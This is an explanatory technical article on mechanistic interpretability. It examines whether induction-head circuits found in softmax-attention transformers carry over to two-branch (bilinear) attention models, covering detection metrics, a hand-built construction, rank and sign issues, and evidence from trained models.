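# Do induction mechanisms transfer between softmax attention and gated attention models?

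## What is an induction circuit, and which architectures are being compared?

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in a transformer language model that together continue a pattern from earlier in the input. If the input contains "A B" and later "A" again, the circuit makes "B" a more probable next token, whatever A and B are. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how the circuit works in two-layer models by multiplying out the weight matrices and analyzing the products. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines induction in transformers of many sizes.

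The 2021 account assumes softmax attention, the standard way of turning scores between tokens into weights. Two-branch attention instead multiplies two sets of scores together and applies no softmax. Whether the circuit still works after that change matters because induction is one of the few language model behaviours that researchers can trace from the weights to the output. If the circuit needs softmax, then some of what seemed to be true of transformers in general is true only of those with softmax attention.

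### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model of this kind splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at every position, which token comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

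Because each layer only adds to the stream, what it writes stays there until another layer cancels it. Layers can also write to different subspaces of the vector without interfering with one another. The stream at a single position can therefore hold the identity of its own token in one subspace and that of a neighbouring token in another, which the induction circuit depends on.

Transformers alternate two sorts of layer. Feed-forward layers process each position by itself. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head first computes a score for position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

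$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key. Some rule then converts scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the head adds a weighted sum to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The four matrices affect what the head does only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends to a position.

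The two halves are separable enough that one can record all of a model's attention weights in one run and freeze them in a second, which makes each head a purely linear map. The separation also limits what a head can do, as Elhage and colleagues found in the weights of their one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the half that determines where the head attends can't pass the other half any information about which ending goes with which preposition.

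### The circuit at work on A B C A

Take the input A B C A with a start marker in front, and suppose that the model should continue with B.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and its OV circuit copies that earlier token's identity into a separate subspace. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4, the repeated A, computes its query from the token at that position and its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head filled. Each key therefore carries the identity of the token *before* the key's own position.

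| Position | Token there | Predecessor written by the previous-token head, used as key | Matches the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | no |
| 1 | A | start | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

Only position 2 matches. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of about 0.99. The value vector comes from B, the token at position 2, and the OV circuit writes it into the residual stream at position 4 in a direction that the unembedding maps to a higher logit for B. The head therefore reads two different subspaces at position 2, using the predecessor for the key and the token itself for the value. In the general notation of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the circuit takes tokens $x_1,\dots,x_j$, finds an earlier position $i$ with $x_i = x_j$, and raises the logit of $x_{i+1}$.

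If the current token has not appeared earlier in the input, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the start marker and do nothing. The start marker then acts as an attention sink, a position that receives attention but contributes little content.

The induction head needs an earlier attention head to work. As Olsson and colleagues explain, an attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions it compares. Before any attention layer has run, the stream at position 2 contains B and perhaps some positional information, but nothing that depends on A. The score between positions 4 and 2 would therefore be the same for A B C A and D B C A, even though the induction head should predict B only in the first. The earlier head has to add information about the preceding token to the stream at position 2. Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement K-composition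 because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. They found induction heads in two-layer models but none in one-layer models.

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. A head attends to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in the training data, and repeats them. This can look a lot like induction on ordinary prose, but it doesn't work on random tokens.

The two-head description is incomplete even for the model it was based on. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head feeding the induction heads, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would allow them to match more than one token of context.

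### How researchers detect it

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on crude copying based on statistics from training. It must have two properties, each measured separately.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of a circuit in the model GPT-2 small, defines it as the average attention probability from a repeated token to the token that came after its first occurrence. In the example, that is the weight from position 4 to position 2. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) runs the model on four consecutive copies of a random sequence of length L, drawn from the vocabulary without its 4% most common and 4% least common tokens. For every token from the second copy onwards, it adds up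 the attention to the positions just after that token's earlier occurrences. It then divides the total by 3L and averages the result over 100 such sequences. A head that attended only to induction targets would score 1.

The definition is easy to misstate. Olsson and colleagues corrected their own wording six months after publication. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe the score as attention from the second A back to the first A, position 1 in the example. A head could score perfectly under that description without ever attending to the token the model needs to copy, so "prefix matching" scores from two papers may not measure the same thing.

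Another variant corrects for attention sinks. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescales the results to sum to one. A position that receives a lot of attention but has a tiny value vector then counts for little.

The copying score measures whether a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. *Interpretability in the Wild* checks this by taking the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vector of B. Elhage and colleagues test the OV circuit without running any text. They multiply it out into a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token and examine its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the OV circuits of the induction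 heads in the two-layer model have mostly positive ones. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues report that some heads in their larger models match prefixes well but fail the copying test, because they lower the logit of the token they attend to. Neither the prefix-matching score nor the copying score carries over safely to two-branch attention, where weights can be negative and need not sum to a fixed value.

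Both measures are correlational, because a head may match and copy without the model's prediction depending on it. Ablation tests for that dependence by removing a component's contribution, either setting it to zero or replacing it with an average over many inputs, and measuring how much worse the model predicts. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that ablating heads that carry a compact representation of the task significantly degraded Pythia 6.9B's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier work had instead proposed induction circuits, which use a different set of heads, as the main mechanism for this ability.

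Ablation results also need careful interpretation. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads *other* than induction heads increased their measure of in-context learning, which is the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. This is probably because damaging ordinary prediction left more room for context to improve predictions. Removing a head can also disrupt later feed-forward layers by shifting their usual inputs, even if the head had no meaningful role.

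A more demanding test is to replace a component with an idealised version of itself. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, reported doing this for two-layer models. He measured how much of the loss caused by ablating a head could be recovered by an idealised attention pattern. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The rule as usually stated therefore leaves out about a third of what the trained induction head contributes, and adding two-token matches still leaves out about a quarter. These results come from a small softmax model with no feed-forward layers, which is the most favourable case available for the rule.

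### The architectures

The comparison involves two separate changes to the transformer. One replaces the rule that turns scores into attention weights. The other replaces the feed-forward layer. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give the formulas for two-branch attention (which they call bilinear attention) and for the bilinear layer. SwiGLU comes from Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In common notation, leaving out constant scaling factors and bias terms:

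| Component | Where it sits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | attention | $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} \big/ \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}$ |
| Two-branch attention | attention | $a_{ij} = s^{(1)}_{ij} \times s^{(2)}_{ij}$ |
| Ordinary feed-forward layer | feed-forward | $D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Lx)$ |
| Bilinear layer | feed-forward | $D\,(Lx \odot Rx)$ |
| SwiGLU | feed-forward | $D\,(\mathrm{swish}(Lx) \odot Rx)$ |

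Here $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ are scores from two independent sets of query and key matrices, $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Swish multiplies a number by its sigmoid, $\mathrm{swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Scores can be any real numbers. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out, softmax makes the weights non-negative and forces them to add up to one. Raising one position's score therefore lowers the weights of all the others. In two-branch attention, a position's weight is the product of its two branch scores and doesn't depend on the scores at other positions. If the branches give scores of 2 and 3, the weight is 6. If they give 2 and −3, the weight is −6 and the head subtracts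 the value vector, while two negative scores give a positive weight.

People build models this way to make them easier to analyze. Each branch is a product of two residual-stream vectors, so an attention weight is a polynomial of degree four, and multiplying by the value vector makes the head's output a polynomial of degree five. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this design because, without exponentials or division, they can compare whole layers algebraically from the model's weights.

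SwiGLU, by contrast, acts on each position separately, so its formula contains only one $x$. A model that adopts SwiGLU keeps the same queries, keys, scores and softmax. SwiGLU can affect an induction circuit only indirectly, by changing what the heads read from the residual stream. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists it as a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

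SwiGLU is closely related to the bilinear layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) note in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that the general form of Swish, $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, becomes linear when $\beta$ is zero, which turns SwiGLU into a bilinear layer. Both layers also resemble two-branch attention, since all three multiply two projections of the stream. But the choice of feed-forward layer is independent of the choice of attention. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each pairing of SwiGLU or a bilinear layer with softmax or two-branch attention.

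### Three things called "gated attention"

In the title question, "gated" refers to two-branch attention, where one set of scores multiplies, and so gates, the other. In the literature, the term also refers to at least two other designs.

The more common use is for a gate on the *output* of softmax attention. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested several places to put such a gate. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) gives the usual form. If $y_i$ is the weighted sum of value vectors that a head has computed at position $i$, the gated head passes on

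$$\tilde{y}_i = \sigma(W_G\, x_i) \odot y_i$$

with $W_G$ a learned matrix. Every entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) accordingly describes it as a contraction, one that varies by token and by feature. It can shrink what the head writes, or all but silence it, and it can never flip a sign. And as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) observes, it does not directly alter the normalised attention weights. An induction head in such a model still finds its match by softmax, exactly as in the worked example, and the gate then adjusts how much of the copied token gets through. An induction head in an output-gated model is for that reason weak evidence about two-branch attention, where the matching step itself has changed.

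The remaining use of "gated" is in linear attention models, which drop the exponential and keep a running sum of key–value products in a fixed-size matrix, so they don't have to revisit every earlier position. At each step, a decay gate multiplies this matrix by a factor between 0 and 1, which determines how quickly information from older tokens fades. The gate doesn't use a second set of queries and keys.

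The term "bilinear attention" is also ambiguous. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) uses it for heads with a single score that is a bilinear form in two token vectors, and proves that ordinary query–key–value attention can be rewritten that way. By that definition, nearly every transformer in use has bilinear attention.

### What would it mean for the mechanism to transfer?

"Do induction mechanisms transfer?" can ask for three things, and they come apart.

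The weakest form of transfer is the same behaviour, which we can test by checking whether a two-branch model predicts the repetition when given a repeated string of random tokens. A positive result would be interesting but would be little evidence of how the model does it.

A stronger claim is that the models divide the work in the same way, with one head writing the identity of the preceding token and a later head using that record to find its target and copy the token there. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, even among softmax models. *Induction heads—illustrated* describes an alternative circuit, also mentioned by Elhage and colleagues, that uses positions. An earlier head attends from the repeated A to the first A and copies its *position*. The later head shifts that position by one, attends there and copies B. Its prefix-matching and copying scores could therefore equal those of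 an ordinary induction head, even though no previous-token head contributes. This circuit seems to form less readily, and it needs positional information in the residual stream. The two-branch models of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use rotary embeddings, which put position only into the queries and keys, so this circuit is an unlikely explanation there unless the model reconstructs positions itself.

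The strongest claim is that both models run the same algorithm. This would remain in question even if a two-branch model had a previous-token head and a later head that reads from it. In the worked example, the softmax model's weight of 0.99 depended heavily on the exponential, which turned scores of 6 and 0 into a ratio of about 400 to 1, and on the division, which reduced the weights of the non-matching positions. Two-branch attention has neither, so the scores themselves must suppress the wrong positions. It is unclear whether a head that selects its target this way runs the same algorithm or only plays the same role in the circuit.

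## How could two-branch attention carry out induction?

Two-branch attention can support an induction circuit in principle, and one can build a two-layer example by hand. The example below is derived from the formula, under assumptions stated along the way, and does not describe heads observed in a trained model.

### Matching and copying, step by step

Take the input A B C A again, with the start marker in front. Suppose a previous-token head in the first layer has done its job, so that the residual stream at position $j$ holds two vectors in separate subspaces: $t_j$ for the token at that position and $p_j$ for the token before it. In the second layer, both branches of the induction head build their queries from $t_i$ and their keys from $p_j$. Each score then compares the current token with the predecessor of a candidate position:

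$$s^{(1)}_{ij} = t_i^{T} M_1\, p_j, \qquad s^{(2)}_{ij} = t_i^{T} M_2\, p_j$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the QK circuits of the two branches. Let each score be 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0.1 when they differ. The head multiplies the two scores, so position 2 gets a weight of 1 and every other position gets 0.01.

The OV circuit reads $t_j$ and writes it in a direction that raises the same token's logit, by an amount $g$ for each unit of weight. If the value vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, the logit of a token $v$ rises by

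$$g \sum_{j\,:\,\text{token}_j = v} a_{ij}$$

B therefore gains $g$, A gains $0.02g$ (from positions 1 and 4) and C gains $0.01g$, so the head completes the pattern without using an exponential or division.

Two-branch attention differs from softmax attention in that its factors can be negative and it does not divide their product by a sum. Softmax attention can also multiply two factors, because $e^{s_1+s_2} = e^{s_1}e^{s_2}$ when a head's score is the sum of two comparisons.

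Without the exponential, a head also can't sharpen its selection by scaling up its scores. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so doubling every score squares those ratios. In a two-branch head, doubling the scores in both branches makes every weight four times as large, but the ratios don't change. To select its target more sharply, the head has to make the non-matching scores smaller relative to the matching ones.

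### One match among a thousand

If the context has 1,000 non-matching positions alongside the one match, the products are still 1 and 0.01. The non-matching weights add up to 10, so the match holds only 1/11 of the total, which would look like a failure in a softmax head. But the non-matching weights are spread over many different tokens, so a token that occurs once elsewhere in the context gains only $0.01g$, while B gains $g$.

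A softmax head gives the same ratios if its matching score exceeds the others by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. It puts 1/11 on the match and 1/1,100 on each other position, which is the two-branch pattern divided by 11. The divisor depends on how much else is in the context. With only ten other positions, the same softmax head puts 0.91 on the match, so copying becomes ten times weaker as the context grows from ten other positions to 1,000. To keep 90% of the weight on the match among 1,000 others, the head needs a margin $m$ that satisfies

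$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + 1000} = 0.9, \qquad m = \ln 9000 \approx 9.1$$

The two-branch head gives B a gain of $g$ in both contexts and needs no such margin.

Its weak point is common tokens. If "the" fills 100 of the 1,000 non-matching positions, it collects $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, the same as B. A softmax head with a margin of 4.6 has the same problem, but it can raise the margin to 9.1, which reduces the total for "the" to about a ninetieth of B's.

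In the two-branch head, errors from non-matching tokens can partly cancel because their signs vary. Two random unit vectors with $d$ entries typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.09 for $d = 128$, close to the 0.1 assumed above, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors in the two branches are independent, each non-matching product is about $1/d$ in size with a random sign, so 100 occurrences of "the" add up to about 0.08, instead of the 0.78 they would reach if every product were positive. The simpler variant that *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes, in which both branches share the same queries and keys, lacks this cancellation because its weights are squares, which makes every error positive.

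The assumption that value vectors are orthogonal also matters. Suppose the value vectors have length 1 and all share a component of length 0.2. In the original example, the 1,000 non-matching positions have a total weight of 10, so they contribute $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ in that direction, twice the length of the match's contribution. Later layers could learn to subtract a constant shift, but this shift grows with context length. A softmax head can't produce more than 0.2 in that direction, because its weights add up to one.

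### Repeated matches, and none

Softmax attention averages over matches and keeps only their proportions, while two-branch attention adds them up, so its output also depends on how many there are. Suppose A has appeared four times, followed by B three times and by C once. A softmax head with a wide margin gives B 3/4 of its weight and C 1/4, while a two-branch head gives B a total of 3 and C a total of 1. If B had followed A thirty times and C ten times, the softmax weights would be the same, but the two-branch totals would be 30 and 10.

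The count is useful, since ten repetitions are better evidence than one. The problem is that each further match adds $g$ to B's logit, which multiplies the odds of B by $e^g$. With $g = 2$, one match multiplies the odds by 7.4, and nine matches by about 66 million.

A softmax head can keep some of the count by using the start token as a competitor. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied transformers on sequences in which the last $k$ tokens determine the probabilities for the next one, with a new random rule for every sequence. They constructed a two-layer softmax circuit that turns its matches directly into a probability. If we keep only exact matches, their formula reduces to

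$$P(v) = \frac{w\,n_v + b/|V|}{w\,n + b}$$

where $n$ is the number of matches, $n_v$ is the number followed by $v$, $w$ is the exponentiated score of a match, $b$ is that of the start token and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The start token works like a fixed number of imaginary observations spread evenly over the vocabulary, which statisticians call pseudo-counts. If $b = 3w$, the matches hold 1/4 of the weight after one match, 1/2 after three and 3/4 after nine.

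A two-branch head can compute the counts in the numerator, but it can't form the denominator, because its output is a polynomial. A later part of the model has to limit the total. Riggs's language models use RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length and so limits how much repeated matches can change it. But the two-layer model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained normalises only just before the unembedding, where it divides every position by one number calculated from the first token's vector. That number doesn't change as matches accumulate, so an induction head's contribution to the logits would grow in proportion to the count unless another head opposed it.

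If there is no match and no start token to serve as an attention sink, the softmax circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues built falls back on shorter matches, and finally on how often each token has occurred in the context. In a context of ten non-matching tokens, it puts a weight of 0.1 on each. The two-branch head in the worked example puts 0.01 on each, and its output would be zero if its non-matching scores were exactly zero.

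### How the branches could share the work

So far both branches have made the same comparison, but the formula also allows them to do different jobs.

| Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| matches the current token | matches the current token | 1 for a match, 0.01 otherwise |
| matches the current token | constant at 1 | 1 for a match, 0.1 otherwise |
| matches the current token | falls with distance | a recent match outweighs an old one |
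| matches the current token | matches the token before it | 1 if both match, 0.1 if one does, 0.01 if neither does |

A constant branch leaves half of the mechanism unused and lets through ten times as much background, but it is easy to build. In the model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, queries and keys have bias terms, which are learned and don't depend on the token. Rotary embeddings rotate pairs of entries by an angle proportional to position, so a score that comes from the biases alone depends only on the distance between two positions. Each branch has 32 entries per head, or 16 pairs. Under the usual rotary formula, with the model's base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns by 0.00018 radians per token. Its cosine falls by less than half a percent over the 512-token context, so it is practically constant. Another pair turns by 0.0032 radians per token, and its cosine falls from 1 to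 0 over about 500 tokens, which would give a branch that favours recent matches.

The last row of the table would make the head match a longer prefix. This requires more from the first layer, because the key must carry the two tokens before the candidate position and the query must carry the current token and the one before it. Softmax models do something similar. In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed, $k$ heads in the first layer copy the last $k$ tokens, and a single head in the second layer adds a bonus $\beta$ for every token that matches. After the exponential, each matching token multiplies the candidate's weight by $e^{\beta}$. Large values of $\beta$ leave only exact matches, while moderate ones let partial matches contribute. They found the expected attention patterns in trained transformers.

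The two-branch head can reproduce those ratios exactly for two tokens. Its weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for two, one and no matches are the same as softmax's before normalization, with $\beta = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. It can't do this for three tokens because it has only two factors, so one branch would have to add two comparisons. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0.1, the second match in that branch raises its score from 1.1 to 2, less than double, whereas softmax would multiply the weight by ten again.

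The non-matching score also determines whether the head can fall back on a shorter match. If it is zero, a candidate that shares only the current token gets no weight. Such a head would still score almost perfectly on the standard test, because in a repeated random sequence the preceding token nearly always matches too. A better test would use inputs like X A B … Y A, in which only A recurs. A head whose two branches both match A would still predict B there, but a head that requires both the current and preceding tokens to match would not. Disabling one branch at a time would be a more direct check.

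### The rank limit and the previous-token head

Multiplying two scores is the same as taking one dot product between much longer vectors:

$$(q_1\cdot k_1)(q_2\cdot k_2) = (q_1\otimes q_2)\cdot(k_1\otimes k_2)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the list of all products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other. If each vector has $d$ entries, the list has $d^2$. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs uses this identity to show that the matrix of weights, before the causal mask hides later positions, has rank (the largest number of linearly independent rows) at most $d^2$, or 16,384 for a head dimension of 128. Softmax has no comparable limit, since exponentiating a low-rank matrix of scores can produce a matrix of full rank.

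The same identity lets the head sum the products of long keys and values first and apply the query afterwards. Computation then grows with the length of the sequence instead of its square, which saves computation once the sequence is longer than $d^2$. For dimension 128, the text of Riggs's post gives this threshold as 1,600 tokens, but the inequality beside it correctly gives about 16,000.

A previous-token head looks like the component most at risk from a rank limit, because every position needs to attend somewhere different. Its weights form a matrix with a row for each attending position and a column for each attended one. If the head attends only to the preceding position, the entries just below the diagonal are all 1 and everything below them is 0. Removing the first row and the last column puts those 1s on the diagonal of a smaller matrix. This matrix has full rank whatever values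 lie above its diagonal, including any that the mask hides, because it has only zeros below the diagonal. An exact previous-token head over $n$ positions therefore needs a rank of at least $n-1$.

In the model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, eight heads share 256 dimensions, so each branch has 32 entries and the two-branch rank limit is 1,024. Exact previous-token attention over the model's 512-token context needs a rank of 511, which is within that limit but too high for a single unnormalised branch, whose rank is at most 32. With a head dimension of 128, the two-branch limit allows exact previous-token attention over as many as 16,385 positions, but not over a million.

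Rotary embeddings impose a tighter constraint. For a given pair of tokens, each branch's score is a sum of 16 cosines of the distance, each with an adjustable size and phase. These 32 adjustable numbers are enough to make the score zero at any 31 chosen distances. Two branches together can cover 62 distances, but an exact previous-token head over 512 positions needs zeros at 511, so some attention will probably leak to other positions. Softmax can suppress the leak by scaling up the scores, which is how D'Angelo and colleagues obtain exact copying in their construction. Scaling doesn't help a two-branch head.

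Approximate previous-token attention may be good enough. The softmax head that Elhage and colleagues traced attends most strongly to the previous token, but also to the current token and the one two back. If both branches of the induction head read the information from these extra tokens, its effect shrinks. Suppose the previous-token head writes the right token with weight 1 and the one before it with weight 0.2. A false match on the earlier token then scores 0.2 in each branch, so its final weight is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

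The rank limit may matter more for the induction head. That head needs to compare tokens, and a perfect comparison table for the 4,096 tokens in this model's vocabulary would have a rank of 4,096, four times the limit, so some pairs of different tokens must have nonzero scores. By the estimate above, two random tokens would have a product of around 1/32, or 0.03, in a head of dimension 32. A score of that size is tolerable for a single token in a short context, but it makes the problem of common tokens worse.

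### Four sign patterns for one head

If both branch scores change sign, their product stays the same. If one branch changes sign, the weight changes sign, and changing the sign of the OV circuit cancels it. Four different-looking heads therefore compute the same thing:

| Branch 1 on a match | Branch 2 on a match | Attention weight | OV circuit alone | Effect on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | raises B | up |
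| negative | negative | positive | raises B | up |
| positive | negative | negative | lowers B | up |
| negative | positive | negative | lowers B | up |

Reversing the signs in the OV column gives four heads that all lower B. The sizes are as arbitrary as the signs, because multiplying one branch by 10 and dividing the OV circuit by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

Because of this symmetry, every training run that ends with a positive weight on the match should have an equally likely mirror-image run that ends with a negative weight. Initial weights normally come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, and the common optimisers reverse their step when the gradient is reversed. If two-branch models do form induction heads, about half of those heads should therefore attend to their target negatively.

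The sign of the previous-token head's output doesn't affect the induction head's attention weight if both branches read that output. When the previous-token head writes the negative of the preceding token, both scores change sign and the weight stays the same. If only one branch reads the output, the weight changes sign too.

Signs have cancelled in a trained model, although not in an induction head. A researcher trained a two-layer, attention-only model with two-branch attention on a toy language with known rules. Four rules linked a word to another up to eight positions earlier. For example, "big" leads to "at" if "beach" appeared earlier within that range. Two of the rules appeared as positive entries in the QK circuit, and the other two as negative entries paired with negative entries in the OV circuit, so their effect on the right word was positive. These rules concern particular words,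 whereas induction has to work for any token, so the example shows only that training can produce the double negative.

It also suggests that the sign of the attention weight may differ between tokens. A two-branch head would copy every token correctly if it gave matches a weight of +1 for half the vocabulary and −1 for the other half, and its OV circuit copied the first half and negated the second.

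Negative weights would also let a two-branch head with one OV circuit that copies tokens add B and subtract A at the same position. The head would then predict the continuation while discouraging a repeat of the current token. Because softmax weights can't be negative, a softmax model would need a second head for the subtraction.

### Why the usual measures fail, and what could replace them

The usual prefix-matching score, which *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also uses, is an average of attention weights. For a perfect two-branch induction head, this average can be 1, −1, or 10 after a harmless rescaling. For the head with mixed signs, it is about 0. A head whose OV circuit is almost zero can score 50 without affecting the prediction.

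Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights doesn't solve the problem. If a match has a weight of 1 and two other positions have −0.5 and −0.49, the sum is 0.01 and the match's normalized weight is 100. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this but gives the head in the thousand-token example a score of 1/11, even though that head copies well.

The eigenvalue test for copying also fails. A head with a negative weight and a negated OV circuit has mostly negative eigenvalues, so the test would classify it as suppressing the tokens that it copies. The mixed-sign head has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, as a random matrix does, so it would fail both measures while performing induction perfectly. Elhage and colleagues checked their softmax heads by plotting the positivity of the QK eigenvalues against that of the OV eigenvalues, and the induction heads all fell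 in the corner where both are high. Two-branch heads have three such quantities, and four of the eight corners correspond to copying.

Measures based on what the head writes avoid these problems. The contribution that reaches position $i$ from position $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

Every change of sign or scale described above leaves $c_{ij}$ unchanged. To measure matching, we can count how often the induction target has the longest $c_{ij}$ of all available positions. In the thousand-token example, the target's $c_{ij}$ has length 1, against 0.01 for the others. Comparing lengths this way extends the value-weighted attention that Elhage and colleagues plot for softmax models.

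For copying, one can measure how much the contribution from the target raises B's logit relative to the average token:

$$(u_B - \bar{u})\cdot c_{i,\text{target}}$$

Here $u_B$ is the unembedding vector of B and $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. The result is positive for all four heads in the sign table and negative for their suppressing counterparts. The dot product of $u_B$ with the head's whole output is also unaffected by the sign changes, but it includes contributions from B's appearances elsewhere in the context and from any component that the value vectors share.

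A test that uses only the weights needs to consider the three matrices together. For each token, the test multiplies the matching scores from both branches by the amount the OV circuit raises that token's own logit, then counts the tokens with a positive product. The OV amount is a diagonal entry of the expanded OV matrix, and Elhage and colleagues considered using these diagonal entries as an alternative to eigenvalues. Both matching scores must include the path through the previous-token head. With rotary embeddings the scores also vary with distance, so the test has to cover several distances. It also assumes that both branches match the same token. If a head has a positional branch, that branch's score at the chosen distance replaces the second matching score.

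## What is known from trained two-branch models, and does SwiGLU matter?

Trained two-branch models predict text almost as well as softmax models of similar size. No published study seems to have checked whether they contain induction heads, so the case that they copy the way softmax models do is indirect. The case that SwiGLU makes little difference is stronger, because no feed-forward layer can fetch a token from another position.

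### Riggs's four models

For *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs trained four models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and compared how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20. SwiGLU and bilinear layers performed about equally well. Switching to two-branch attention increased the number of batches needed by about 4%.

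Riggs himself estimates only that two-branch attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The comparison has confounds in both directions. A two-branch head has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. In one released model, with 18 layers and a width of 1,152, the extra matrices add about 48 million weights. With equal parameter counts, the gap would probably have been larger than 4%. But Riggs built on modded-nanoGPT, a training script whose settings he describes as overfitted to softmax models the size of GPT-2 small. Settings chosen for two-branch attention might have narrowed the gap.

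Riggs tried to control for the extra parameters with differential attention, which also has two sets of queries and keys but subtracts one softmax pattern from another. It performed very poorly, about 100% worse by his account, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the model size, the settings or a bug in his code. The extra parameters therefore remain a confound. Softmax also ran much faster because it had an optimised GPU routine, so Riggs's comparison treats all training steps as equally fast.

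At around the size of GPT-2 small, the models with polynomial components did much worse. This could mean that they improve faster with scale, but Riggs attributes it to the borrowed settings, which fit softmax best at that size. He didn't run the settings search that would distinguish the two explanations. Each pairing also has only one model at the larger size, so some of the 4% could be chance variation between training runs.

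Riggs mentions in the comments that he normalises the queries and keys, which the formula for two-branch attention doesn't include. When queries and keys have a fixed length, each branch score depends only on the angle between them, and the attention weight is proportional to the product of two cosines. The hand-built induction head would still work, since larger scores never sharpened its selection, but short queries could no longer switch it off for certain tokens. Normalisation also makes these heads slightly easier to measure, because multiplying one branch's query matrix by 10 no longer changes the attention weights, although changing its sign still does.

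For softmax heads, normalisation limits how far a match can outscore a mismatch. If a head has 128 entries with a typical size of 1 after normalisation, and the model divides scores by $\sqrt{128}$ as usual, no score can exceed 11.3. A head that scores mismatches at 0 can therefore still reach the margin of 9.1 that the thousand-token example required.

### Equal loss does not show equal circuits

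Riggs released the weights, but there appears to be no published measurement of induction in them, not even a test on repeated random tokens. The model names are confusing, so it would help to check the configuration files before running such a test. Riggs labelled two-branch attention "sqrd_attn", which suggests the simpler squared variant. "Bilinear" in a name refers to the feed-forward layer, and "bilinear" together with "gated" means SwiGLU.

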